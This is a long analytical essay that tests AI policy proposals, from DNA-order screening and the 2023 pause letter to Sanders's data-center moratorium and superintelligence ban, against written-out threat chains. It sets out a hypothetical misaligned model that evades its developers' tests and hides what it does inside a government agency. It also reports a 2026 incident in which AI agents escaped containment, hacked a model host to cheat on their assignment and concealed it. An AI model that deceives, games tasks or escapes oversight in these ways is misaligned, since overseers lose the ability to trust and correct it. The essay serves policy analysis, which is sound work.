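# Mismatches between the AI threats people warn about and the remedies they propose

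## What does it mean for a remedy not to match an AI threat?

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) usually propose a measure against the harm they describe. Scientists, companies, campaigners and governments have asked for measures such as pauses in development, duties to publish test results, and limits on exports. One can often judge whether a measure would prevent a harm without settling how likely that harm is.

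The screening of synthetic DNA orders is a small example of a mismatch. Laboratories order DNA online, and a supplier that screens orders checks the customer and checks the sequence for links to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter that the think tank FAI (2026) had helped to organise, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They were concerned that AI is making bioweapons easier to create, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. On November 5 the White House issued a screening policy backed by inspections and penalties. But Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) point out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone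 else?* that the policy binds only people and organisations that take federal research money. It does not stop an attacker with private money from buying from a supplier that does not screen.

A *threat model* is an account of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. A *remedy* is a measure proposed in response, such as a pause, a reporting duty, an export control or a company safeguard. There is a *mismatch* when the remedy would not interrupt the steps the threat model describes, even if everyone complied fully. For example, a rule that applies only to holders of federal grants is a mismatch if the threat model is a privately funded attacker buying DNA. A mismatch does not imply that the threat is large or small, so people who disagree about how seriously to take AI-aided bioweapons can still agree that this rule would not stop this attacker.

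### Three families of threat

The division of AI threats into three families goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article on the legal site Lawfare. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts recognised only two kinds of risk, misuse by a person and accidental failure of the technology. They argued that both descriptions focus on the last step of what is often a much longer chain of causes, and that policy then does the same, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one disputed reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even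 though the trains ran as intended.

*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the looser term "accidents", which fits cases such as a self-driving car misreading the road. *Loss of control* is the extreme form of misalignment, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes competition, work or power, rather than from any one bad actor or faulty model.

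Each family of threats implies that something different would have to change. For misuse it is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and for accidents it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Under the structural perspective, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed poor machine vision. Investigators then established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They did so because an over-sensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better machine vision, the obvious remedy under the first explanation,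 would not have solved the problem because the emergency brake would still have been off.

A whole family is too broad to test a remedy against. For that one needs a single chain with its steps written out.

One example of misuse is someone building a bioweapon with help from AI. (1) A person decides to cause mass harm. (2) He gains access to a capable model and gets around its safeguards. (3) The model helps him choose or design a pathogen and plan the laboratory work. (4) He buys the DNA, or a benchtop machine that prints it. (5) He assembles the pathogen and grows it. (6) He releases it and people fall ill.

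*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) deals with models that could damage national security from the inside, much as a disloyal employee might. A chain for misalignment can be based on it. (1) Training leaves a model with an aim that its developers did not intend. (2) The developers' tests fail to reveal that aim. (3) A government agency gives the model access to its networks and records. (4) The model uses that access to pursue its own aim and hides what it has done. (5) The agency's staff notice too late to reverse the damage or shut the model out.

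The structural chain comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who left open how plausible it is. (1) States adopt AI to collect and process intelligence. (2) The systems become good enough to track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. (3) A nuclear power begins to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. (4) In a crisis, it feels pressure to escalate before it loses those forces. (5) War follows. Nobody in this scenario misuses AI, no model malfunctions, and the fighting need not involve AI.

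Some people working on AI risk think the division between accident and misuse is too neat. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed disasters caused by negligence between the two, because nobody intends them but somebody is at fault. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident doesn't clear anyone of blame, since people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. Uber's engineers would be just as hard to classify. This matters less for judging remedies than it seems to, because a remedy acts on particular steps toward the harm, and people can agree on those steps and still disagree about the label.

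### Five ways to miss

A remedy most plainly fails to match a threat when it addresses a different one. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, compare two American state laws. Colorado's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The media describe both as landmark AI legislation, and Curl and Rozenshtein worry that lawmakers will conclude that a single "AI" bill is enough. A legislator who feared a catastrophe and copied Colorado's act would leave that risk unaddressed.

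A remedy can also apply to the wrong actor. American agencies run insider-risk programmes to spot staff who may turn against their employer. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, these programmes predate agencies' reliance on highly capable models and may not cover those models. If they don't, every agency could run its programme faultlessly while nobody monitored the models. The US export order of June 2026, which barred foreign users in response to a hacking risk, also raises the question of whom a rule should apply to.

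A remedy can also act too late. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that damages and takedown orders come after the event and are little use against a false video in the last days of an election, because voters cannot take back their votes. Even a preventive safeguard can come too late. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups referred to loss-of-control incidents with models that companies had not yet released. A test that a model must pass before its public launch cannot prevent an incident inside the laboratory months earlier.

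Many rules have a *trigger*, a measurable condition that makes them apply, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. If the trigger does not track the danger, harm can occur without the rule applying. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives several examples of models that need little computing power and that people have exploited, or could exploit, to do harm. All of them fall below the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the threshold rule requires nothing of their developers. All of them also run on hardware that export controls do not cover.

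Lastly, a remedy can work at the wrong scale. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises frameworks under which each company reduces the hazards of its own component and nobody checks whether the reductions add up to less harm. It compares this to the recovery from Hurricane Katrina, which treated the broken levee as the hazard and produced a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure had contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay may understate the value of levees, but its point about scale also applies to the nuclear chain. A laboratory that makes its own model perfectly reliable does not reduce one government's fear of another's satellites, and might even increase it.

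### Weak, impossible and incomplete remedies

A remedy can target the right step and still fail, and critics tend to confuse such failures with mismatch. Some remedies are too weak. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research that finds the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. A screening program that catches most dangerous sequences but misses some that AI has redesigned is also too weak, because it makes buying a dangerous sequence harder but not impossible.

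Other remedies require something that nobody can do. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the assumptions behind five American proposals. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, assumed that a developer can completely shut down a model and that a cloud provider can completely cut off a customer. Four of the five proposals assumed a supply of competent outside auditors, but research cited in the study has found that some auditors lack independence and some audit standards are poorly scoped. Neel Guha and colleagues (2024), who describe regulation's own "alignment problem", raise similar doubts about disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

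A remedy may also be incomplete rather than mismatched, if it stops the right step for some people or on some routes but leaves others open. The federal DNA policy is a borderline case. It acts on the right step when a researcher abuses a place in a grant-funded laboratory, but it binds the wrong people when the attacker has private money. Severance and Jordan treat the policy as a workable system with a gap that Congress should close. As a judgment on American defences against bioweapons in general, that seems fairer than calling the policy a mismatch.

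These distinctions matter because the problems need different fixes. If a remedy matches the threat but falls short, its backers can improve it, for example by raising a fine, training auditors or extending a rule to private buyers. Doing more of a mismatched remedy does nothing about the threat, so its backers have to replace it or add a different one.

### The full-obedience test

A remedy does not match a threat if every step in the threat's causal chain would still happen even if everyone fully obeyed the remedy. This test separates mismatch from the other faults.

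The test deliberately assumes that everyone complies and that a measure's backers have all the inspectors, money and goodwill they could want, so that only the design is in question. "Everyone" here means everyone the measure binds except the person or system trying to do harm. Without that exception, a law against mass murder would pass automatically, because anyone who obeyed it would not commit mass murder. A rule that models must not deceive their operators would pass for the same reason. The test adds little for bare prohibitions like these, where the useful question is whether they deter or can be built into the system's behaviour.

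Mandatory screening of DNA orders would cover the whole market under the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would require all providers that sell to American customers to screen orders. In practice, the duty could resemble the November policy, under which suppliers must run every order of 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand) or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers also have to check who each customer is, report any order that raises a flag, and store their records for eight years or more. A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

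Suppose that every supplier and every maker of synthesisers complies. The attacker in the misuse chain still forms his plan, gets round the model's safeguards and ends up with a design, but the supplier refuses his order, and the FBI may hear of it. Without the purchase, the assembly and release do not happen either. Because the block comes late in the chain, it works whichever model the attacker used, including one that he downloaded and stripped of safeguards, and it works if he used none. The remedy is older than the threat. Chemists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first voluntary screening software to the mid-2000s, long before chatbots could discuss virology.

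Attackers can still avoid screening by stealing a natural sample instead of placing an order, or by ordering from a foreign supplier that sells nothing in the United States and so isn't bound by American law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts the limits of jurisdiction among the main policy problems, but suggests that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. These gaps in coverage make the remedy incomplete, but it still matches the threat.

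The same supposition changes nothing in the chain where a misaligned model works inside a government agency. Nobody in that chain buys DNA, so the flawed training, the failed tests, the grant of access and the concealment all still happen. The nuclear chain is also unaffected. But in a different misalignment chain, a model that had escaped control might try to make a pathogen and order the materials itself. That order would reach the same supplier and be refused. Because the test can give different results for chains in the same family, there is good reason to insist that people who warn of "loss of control" write down the steps they have in mind.

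The June letter proposed a remedy that interrupts the danger it named, so it is no criticism of the letter that screening leaves the other two chains alone. Its signers described themselves as holding "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy", and they asked for screening because a bad actor could do outsized harm at that point in the supply chain.

### How published methods compare

Several research groups have published methods for examining AI policy proposals, and each covers some of the questions in this section. Curl and Rozenshtein ask three things about a measure: why (which of six kinds of harm it addresses, from disinformation to psychological damage), how (which of seven factors shape its design) and where (which of seven groups of actors it targets, from chip manufacturers to end users). Their method is good at catching a remedy that addresses a different danger or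 binds the wrong actor. The design factors also cover timing, through the choice between preventing harm and responding to it. Curl and Rozenshtein recognize the problem with triggers too, noting that controls on chips and cloud computing use computing power as a proxy for capability and will miss their target if developers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it. On DNA, their scheme gives the same result as the full-obedience test, since they call enabling platforms, the businesses that turn digital output into physical goods, the last major chokepoint before harm.

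The scheme is weaker on the other two families. Its six categories do not include loss of control, and SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, appears under security threats beside phishing and autonomous weapons. Curl and Rozenshtein say that the list is only illustrative and that they focus on harms from using AI. Still, a lawmaker using the scheme would find a place for bioweapons and lost jobs, but no obvious place for a misaligned model or a nuclear crisis.

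In their CSET study, Narayanan and colleagues also ask three questions: which risks are important to mitigate and who should have primary oversight; who receives tasks and whether they can carry them out; and whether the proposed mechanisms or tools would achieve the proposal's objectives. The third comes closest to the full-obedience test. The second catches remedies that nobody can carry out, which the test by design does not. In practice, though, Narayanan and colleagues answer the third question by collecting assumptions, for example that watermarking is effective or that incident reports are necessary, and comparing which proposals share them. They do not trace a mechanism along a causal chain to see where it would take effect. They also set aside the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures, so a remedy that arrives at the wrong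 time could pass.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores a policy on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The software splits the text into 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to 31 written criteria, and keeps the best score for each criterion. It can compare far more documents than a human reader could, and the team tried it on 883 governance documents besides the 91 used to build it. But the scores measure whether a topic is present, not how strong a provision is. The tool cannot tell whether a clause promotes, restricts or exempts what it mentions, so a bill that freed DNA suppliers from screening might score about as well as one that required them to screen. It would therefore catch a remedy that never touches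 the subject of the warning, but few other mismatches.

Carvão and colleagues incidentally found that single policies pursued several aims at once. The 20 documents they had picked as models of safety and security policy scored on average 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety and security, so they scored slightly higher on the attribute they were not chosen to represent. The researchers acknowledge that some of this result may come from how the software measures meaning. Some may also come from overlapping criteria, since cybersecurity appears under both headings.

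*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closer to the full-obedience test in form. The researchers take scenarios of harm and policy measures that members of the public have already evaluated, and use language models to repeat the evaluation in much larger numbers. Comparing a measure with a written scenario is the right approach, but the ratings only estimate how well the measure would work, and a critic needs to know which step it would stop.

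### Which threat was the remedy for?

A mismatch is hard to establish mainly because speakers often hold several threat models at once and do not always say which one a given proposal is meant to address. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both also signed the DNA letter. Neither man offered screening as a defense against a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything), so the fact that screening would not stop one does not show a mismatch between the statement and the letter.

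ARI's letter to the Senate is a harder case. Its signatories mention catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks, products that endanger users, models that escape human oversight, and models that commit cybercrimes. They ask for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and room for the states to legislate further. They explicitly tie one request to particular threats, citing the escapes and cybercrimes as the reason for examining models before deployment, "both internally and externally". A critic can therefore judge that request against those threats. It does reasonably well, because an independent examination before an agency or company uses a model acts at the step where the developers' own tests fail to reveal the unintended aim. How much it would reveal depends on the examiners' skill, which affects the remedy's strength rather than its match to the threat.

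The request for binding standards is less specific. The signatories link it to national security and the future of American communities, which could cover any of the three families, and they leave the content of the standards to the government. Until someone writes the standards, we can't tell which step they would stop.

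## Would the proposed pauses and bans prevent the disasters their backers describe?

People who fear the worst from AI have usually asked for a halt to the training of larger models, the pursuit of superintelligence, or the building of data centers. These requests are easier to test than ARI's call for binding standards, because it is fairly clear which activities would stop if everyone obeyed.

### Three public statements

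In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked whether people should automate every job, let machines spread propaganda, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

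If every laboratory had complied with the letter, GPT-4 and its weaker rivals would have stayed on sale, so the propaganda could have continued. The pause alone would have delayed each step toward loss of control by six months without removing any. Only the protocols the letter called for could have prevented that outcome, because a company that followed adequate ones would not build a model it could not control. The remedy therefore matches the letter's gravest threat only if people could write such protocols in six months. Its flaw is that nobody knew how to write them, and nobody has managed it in the years since. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

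No leading laboratory paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. But no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months ran out, so the pattern of releases resembled the pause, though without the protocols. Seven companies did promise the White House that July that outsiders would help test their models before release, which was useful but fell far short of safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

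In *A Misleading Open Letter about Sci-Fi AI Dangers Ignores the Real Risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan of the CSET study) argued that the letter had picked the wrong dangers. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right areas of concern, but objected that in each one the signatories had chosen a speculative harm over one that was already hurting people. They worried more about people trusting tools that get facts wrong than about machine-made propaganda, and more about security holes in products with access to private data than about extinction. A pause on larger models would not fix these problems. They also argued that containment, an approach borrowed from nuclear weapons, is poorly suited to a cheap technology that spreads quickly.

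Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, had already given part of a reply in *AI Risk ≠ AGI Risk* (2023). In the near term, he was more worried about mediocre AI in wide use than about superintelligence, but he saw no need to choose between the two concerns. A remedy that doesn't address Kapoor and Narayanan's threats may also still work against the signatories' own. Kapoor and Narayanan were partly right about containment. Cheap imitations of older models have spread much as they expected, but only a few companies can now afford to train a frontier model, which makes a pause on that training easier to police than they supposed.

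In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei signed. Its signatories called reducing the risk a global priority but proposed no measures, so there is no remedy to compare with the threat and nothing for anyone to obey. The Center kept the text short to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the danger seriously. Agreement on the threat did not extend to remedies. When the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill.

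In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement listed harms ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and human extinction. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

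If every developer obeyed the prohibition, nobody would build a superintelligence, so none could kill anyone. This is therefore the closest match of the three. The prohibition would do less to prevent obsolescence and lost liberties, because AI far short of superintelligence can replace clerks and be used to watch citizens. The signatories also did not say who would enforce the prohibition or how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project.

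Neither the United States nor China has adopted the proposed ban on superintelligence. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which would be looser than a ban. Supporters of a ban have turned to legislatures. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, but private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

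### What a pause is supposed to buy

The case for a pause depends on what people would do with the time. Advocates hope that researchers would learn to control stronger systems, governments would hire people who understand them, and laboratories would stop cutting corners to beat each other. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace disputed the common view that slowing down is hopeless because someone else will always press ahead. She argued that societies have held back from other tempting technologies, such as human cloning, and that companies and states have no selfish reason to be the first to build a technology they expect to kill them.

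In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that researchers learn to align AI by working with real systems, so a pause would deprive them of what they most need to study. She expected chips and ideas to accumulate during the pause, causing capabilities to jump when it ended. She also argued that strict rules would push the work underground or into less careful countries.

The objection about research has limited force against the 2023 letter, which left existing models available and withheld only larger ones. The leap is a more serious worry, but it depends on what the pause stops. If companies may not train large models but may keep installing chips, they will have a lot of unused computing capacity when the rule lapses. A halt to construction would prevent that buildup but let research continue. The full-obedience test is no help here, because it shows only whether a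 remedy interrupts the chain of events in question, not whether it starts a worse one.

Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored one bill of each kind, six months apart.

### The moratorium on data centers

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads on the House version, H.R. 9442. The two bills are identical, according to Progressive Secretary's campaign page *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*.

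The bill opens with ten warnings, most of them from the heads of technology companies. Six are about work, such as the prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs. One is about surveillance, one about the speed of change, and one about the electricity that a single Meta data center in Louisiana will use. The remaining warning, about extinction, is Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Sanders then quotes the March 2023 letter and the October 2025 statement as evidence that experts want a pause.

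The pause in the legislation differs from what either group requested. From the day of enactment, nobody may begin or continue "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Those physical criteria reasonably describe a building meant for AI chips.

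The halt lasts until Congress passes laws that expressly end it and meet a long list of conditions. The laws must require federal officials to review AI products before release and approve only those that are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". They must also ensure that the gains from AI reach workers and prevent job displacement. New data centers must not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change, take subsidies or be built without local consent, and the jobs they create must be union jobs.

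A halt to data center construction would directly address the finding on electricity, because a data center that is never built uses no power. It would address the other findings only indirectly. Employers could keep replacing staff with existing models, and Sanders has a separate bill, for a public wealth fund, that addresses who gets the money. Whether the halt would help prevent extinction depends on whether a developer could still train a dangerous model while no new data centers were being built in the country.

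The bill would let companies keep operating the data centers they already have and training models in them. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) puts the number of American data centers of all kinds at more than 4,700, including those under development. How much companies could expand their computing power would depend largely on the word "upgrading", which Sanders does not define. Because the definition of a data center includes its equipment and server racks, swapping old chips for better ones would presumably count as upgrading, and the country's computing power would then stay roughly level. If a court read the word more narrowly, companies could keep expanding within their existing data centers.

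Developers could also build abroad, but the bill would limit this by forbidding exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. Probably hardly any country would have such laws when the ban began, so it would cover most of the world. It would not remove chips already installed in foreign data centers or affect those that China makes for itself.

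The remaining gap is in software. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, after two years a fixed stock of chips could do work that would have required eight times as many chips at the start. S. 4214 would slow the research behind these gains only indirectly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

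By the full-obedience test, then, a construction halt does not interrupt the steps to extinction. It might lengthen the time between them.

### Why legislators reach for the buildings

Defenders of the halt can accept all of this and still think a halt is the best tool available. Algorithms and datasets are easy to copy, but a large data center needs land, a grid connection and thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. An inspector can see whether one is being built without knowing anything about machine learning. Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the general argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect computing power, deny people access to it and measure it, and that its supply chain is unusually concentrated. No other input to AI has all of those properties.

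The sponsors also present the halt as a way to gain time for strong federal safeguards, Noor reported for the Guardian in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. It would presumably create leverage too, since companies that now have reason to lobby against regulation would be unable to build until some of it passed. On this reading, the moratorium is a bargaining position, and the question should be whether the laws that would end it would prevent the disasters its backers describe.

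Those laws would act late, because the condition on safety doesn't require federal review until a company is about to release a product. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. A review before release would not have prevented that.

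The reporting duties also fit the local threat better than the global one. Every quarter, the Secretary of Energy would publish information on each data center under eleven headings, including water and energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. None of the headings covers which models a company trains there or how much computing power the training uses, even though inspectors would already be on site.

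### What voters stopped in November

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on dozens of measures to restrict data centers and passed nearly all of them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), while *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, Newsweek, 2026) puts the total at 47, of which 46 passed. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

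Opponents of the projects talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, and Cohen describes similar local worries about affordability, health and the environment. A local restriction works well against most of these threats. If a company cannot build beside a town, its turbines will not pollute the town's air and its cooling system will not drain the town's wells. The restriction works less well against higher bills, because a utility may spread the cost of new power plants across a region, and a household could end up paying for a data center two counties away.

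The measures do almost nothing to prevent extinction, since a developer that one town refuses can build elsewhere or use the capacity it has. Voters were not trying to prevent extinction, and the ballots covered only data centers, but opposition to data centers and fear of extinction have become hard to separate in national politics. In a Senate speech after the elections, Sanders called AI a national emergency, said it could "threaten the very existence of humanity", and cited the votes on data centers as "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Giella also reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so many voters may well hold both fears.

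### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders's later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, addresses the extinction threat directly. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced the text on September 23. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, they emphasize the July escape and complain that OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover it. They also warn of AI-designed viruses that could kill tens of millions of people, and of machines that humans cannot control.

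The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced systems, those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and an offending company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means forced dissolution.

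The ban's effect depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence, and its sponsors changed the definition within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A strict official could have applied that to models already on the market. According to Stan, the September 23 text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

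That alternative would outlaw the threat itself. In a sense no remedy could match the threat more closely, which is also why the full-obedience test reveals little about it, as with any bare prohibition. But a developer could break this law in good faith. People know whether they are killing someone when they obey a law against murder, whereas a developer may find out what a model can do only by training it and then testing it, sometimes for months. The law would therefore take hold only once the forbidden model existed.

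The sponsors seem to have seen the problem, because several clauses apply earlier. The pause depends on a computation threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers have to budget for computation before they start, so nobody needs to predict what the model will be able to do. Once the pause ends, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

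The design is more serious than the headline suggests. Its precursor clause relies on early signs instead of a line that developers might recognise only after crossing it. But some of those signs have already appeared. Axios reports that the agents in the July incident tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. If that counts as deceiving humans, the department would have to choose almost immediately between banning models that people already use and setting the threshold too high to cover them, which would lose some of the early warning.

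Removing a capability is harder than the summary implies. Researchers can train a model to stop doing something, but they have no reliable way to show that the ability is gone rather than dormant. The clause on supervised destruction is sound for a model that outperforms people at most tasks but stays passive on a server. However, officials would be least able to carry out an order to destroy a system that really could disempower humanity.

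The threat of 20 years in prison for developing a forbidden capability gives researchers a reason to stay well within the limit, but it might also discourage them, though less strongly, from investigating exactly where the limit is. Monitoring by the department would help, provided its inspectors could run their own tests rather than rely on the company's.

The bill requires companies to get approval before public deployment, but that would have come too late to prevent the July escape, as under the moratorium bill. The pause would have prevented it if it had been in force when OpenAI set out to train the models, assuming they were above the threshold. After the pause, preventing a similar escape would depend entirely on inspection during development. The bill therefore addresses the threat its sponsors describe at more than one step, at least inside the United States. Most of the doubts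 are about whether a new department could do the work.

Employees at leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the same report. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but did not endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

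### A halt that other countries could check

An American law does not bind a Chinese laboratory. If the threat is a superintelligence that kills everyone, it makes no difference who builds it, so the disaster could still happen under a domestic ban. The sponsors know this, and their summary mentions export controls as one response. Their bill would also direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but it can't guarantee that other countries will agree.

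Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry have objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. The findings of S. 4214 contain a milder version of the same condition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he *knew* that other countries and companies had also paused, so a rival's promise would not be enough without some way to check it. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

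The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill. They would also track AI chips, let inspectors verify what the chips were doing, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

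Each of these provisions closes a gap in S. 4214. Inspecting existing chips covers the data centers that companies have already built, a coalition covers building abroad, and the limits on research cover better algorithms. If every state joined and obeyed, nobody could take the steps toward superintelligence by any route now known, so the plan passes the test more completely than either of Sanders's bills. It is also much more burdensome, because states would have to police what scientists may investigate. That is far harder to verify than the number of chips in a building, and it weighs more heavily on people who mean no harm. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and that new methods of building AI could weaken the scheme.

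Politicians are asking for less. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Steinhauser has urged Trump and Xi to reach a deal that each side can enforce and verify. Inspections alone would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but they would provide the knowledge Hassabis said he lacked, and a stricter agreement would have little chance without that knowledge.

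### Using the laws that already exist

Some on the left do not share Sanders's alarm. In the American Prospect article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call the mood after a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction "mass panic" and the worst possible setting for making policy. They ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They also distrust the companies' sudden support for restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic are rapidly spending investors' money, and when Amodei suggested that the biggest firms should be free to coordinate a slowdown, Wimbish and Dayen saw the beginnings of a cartel.

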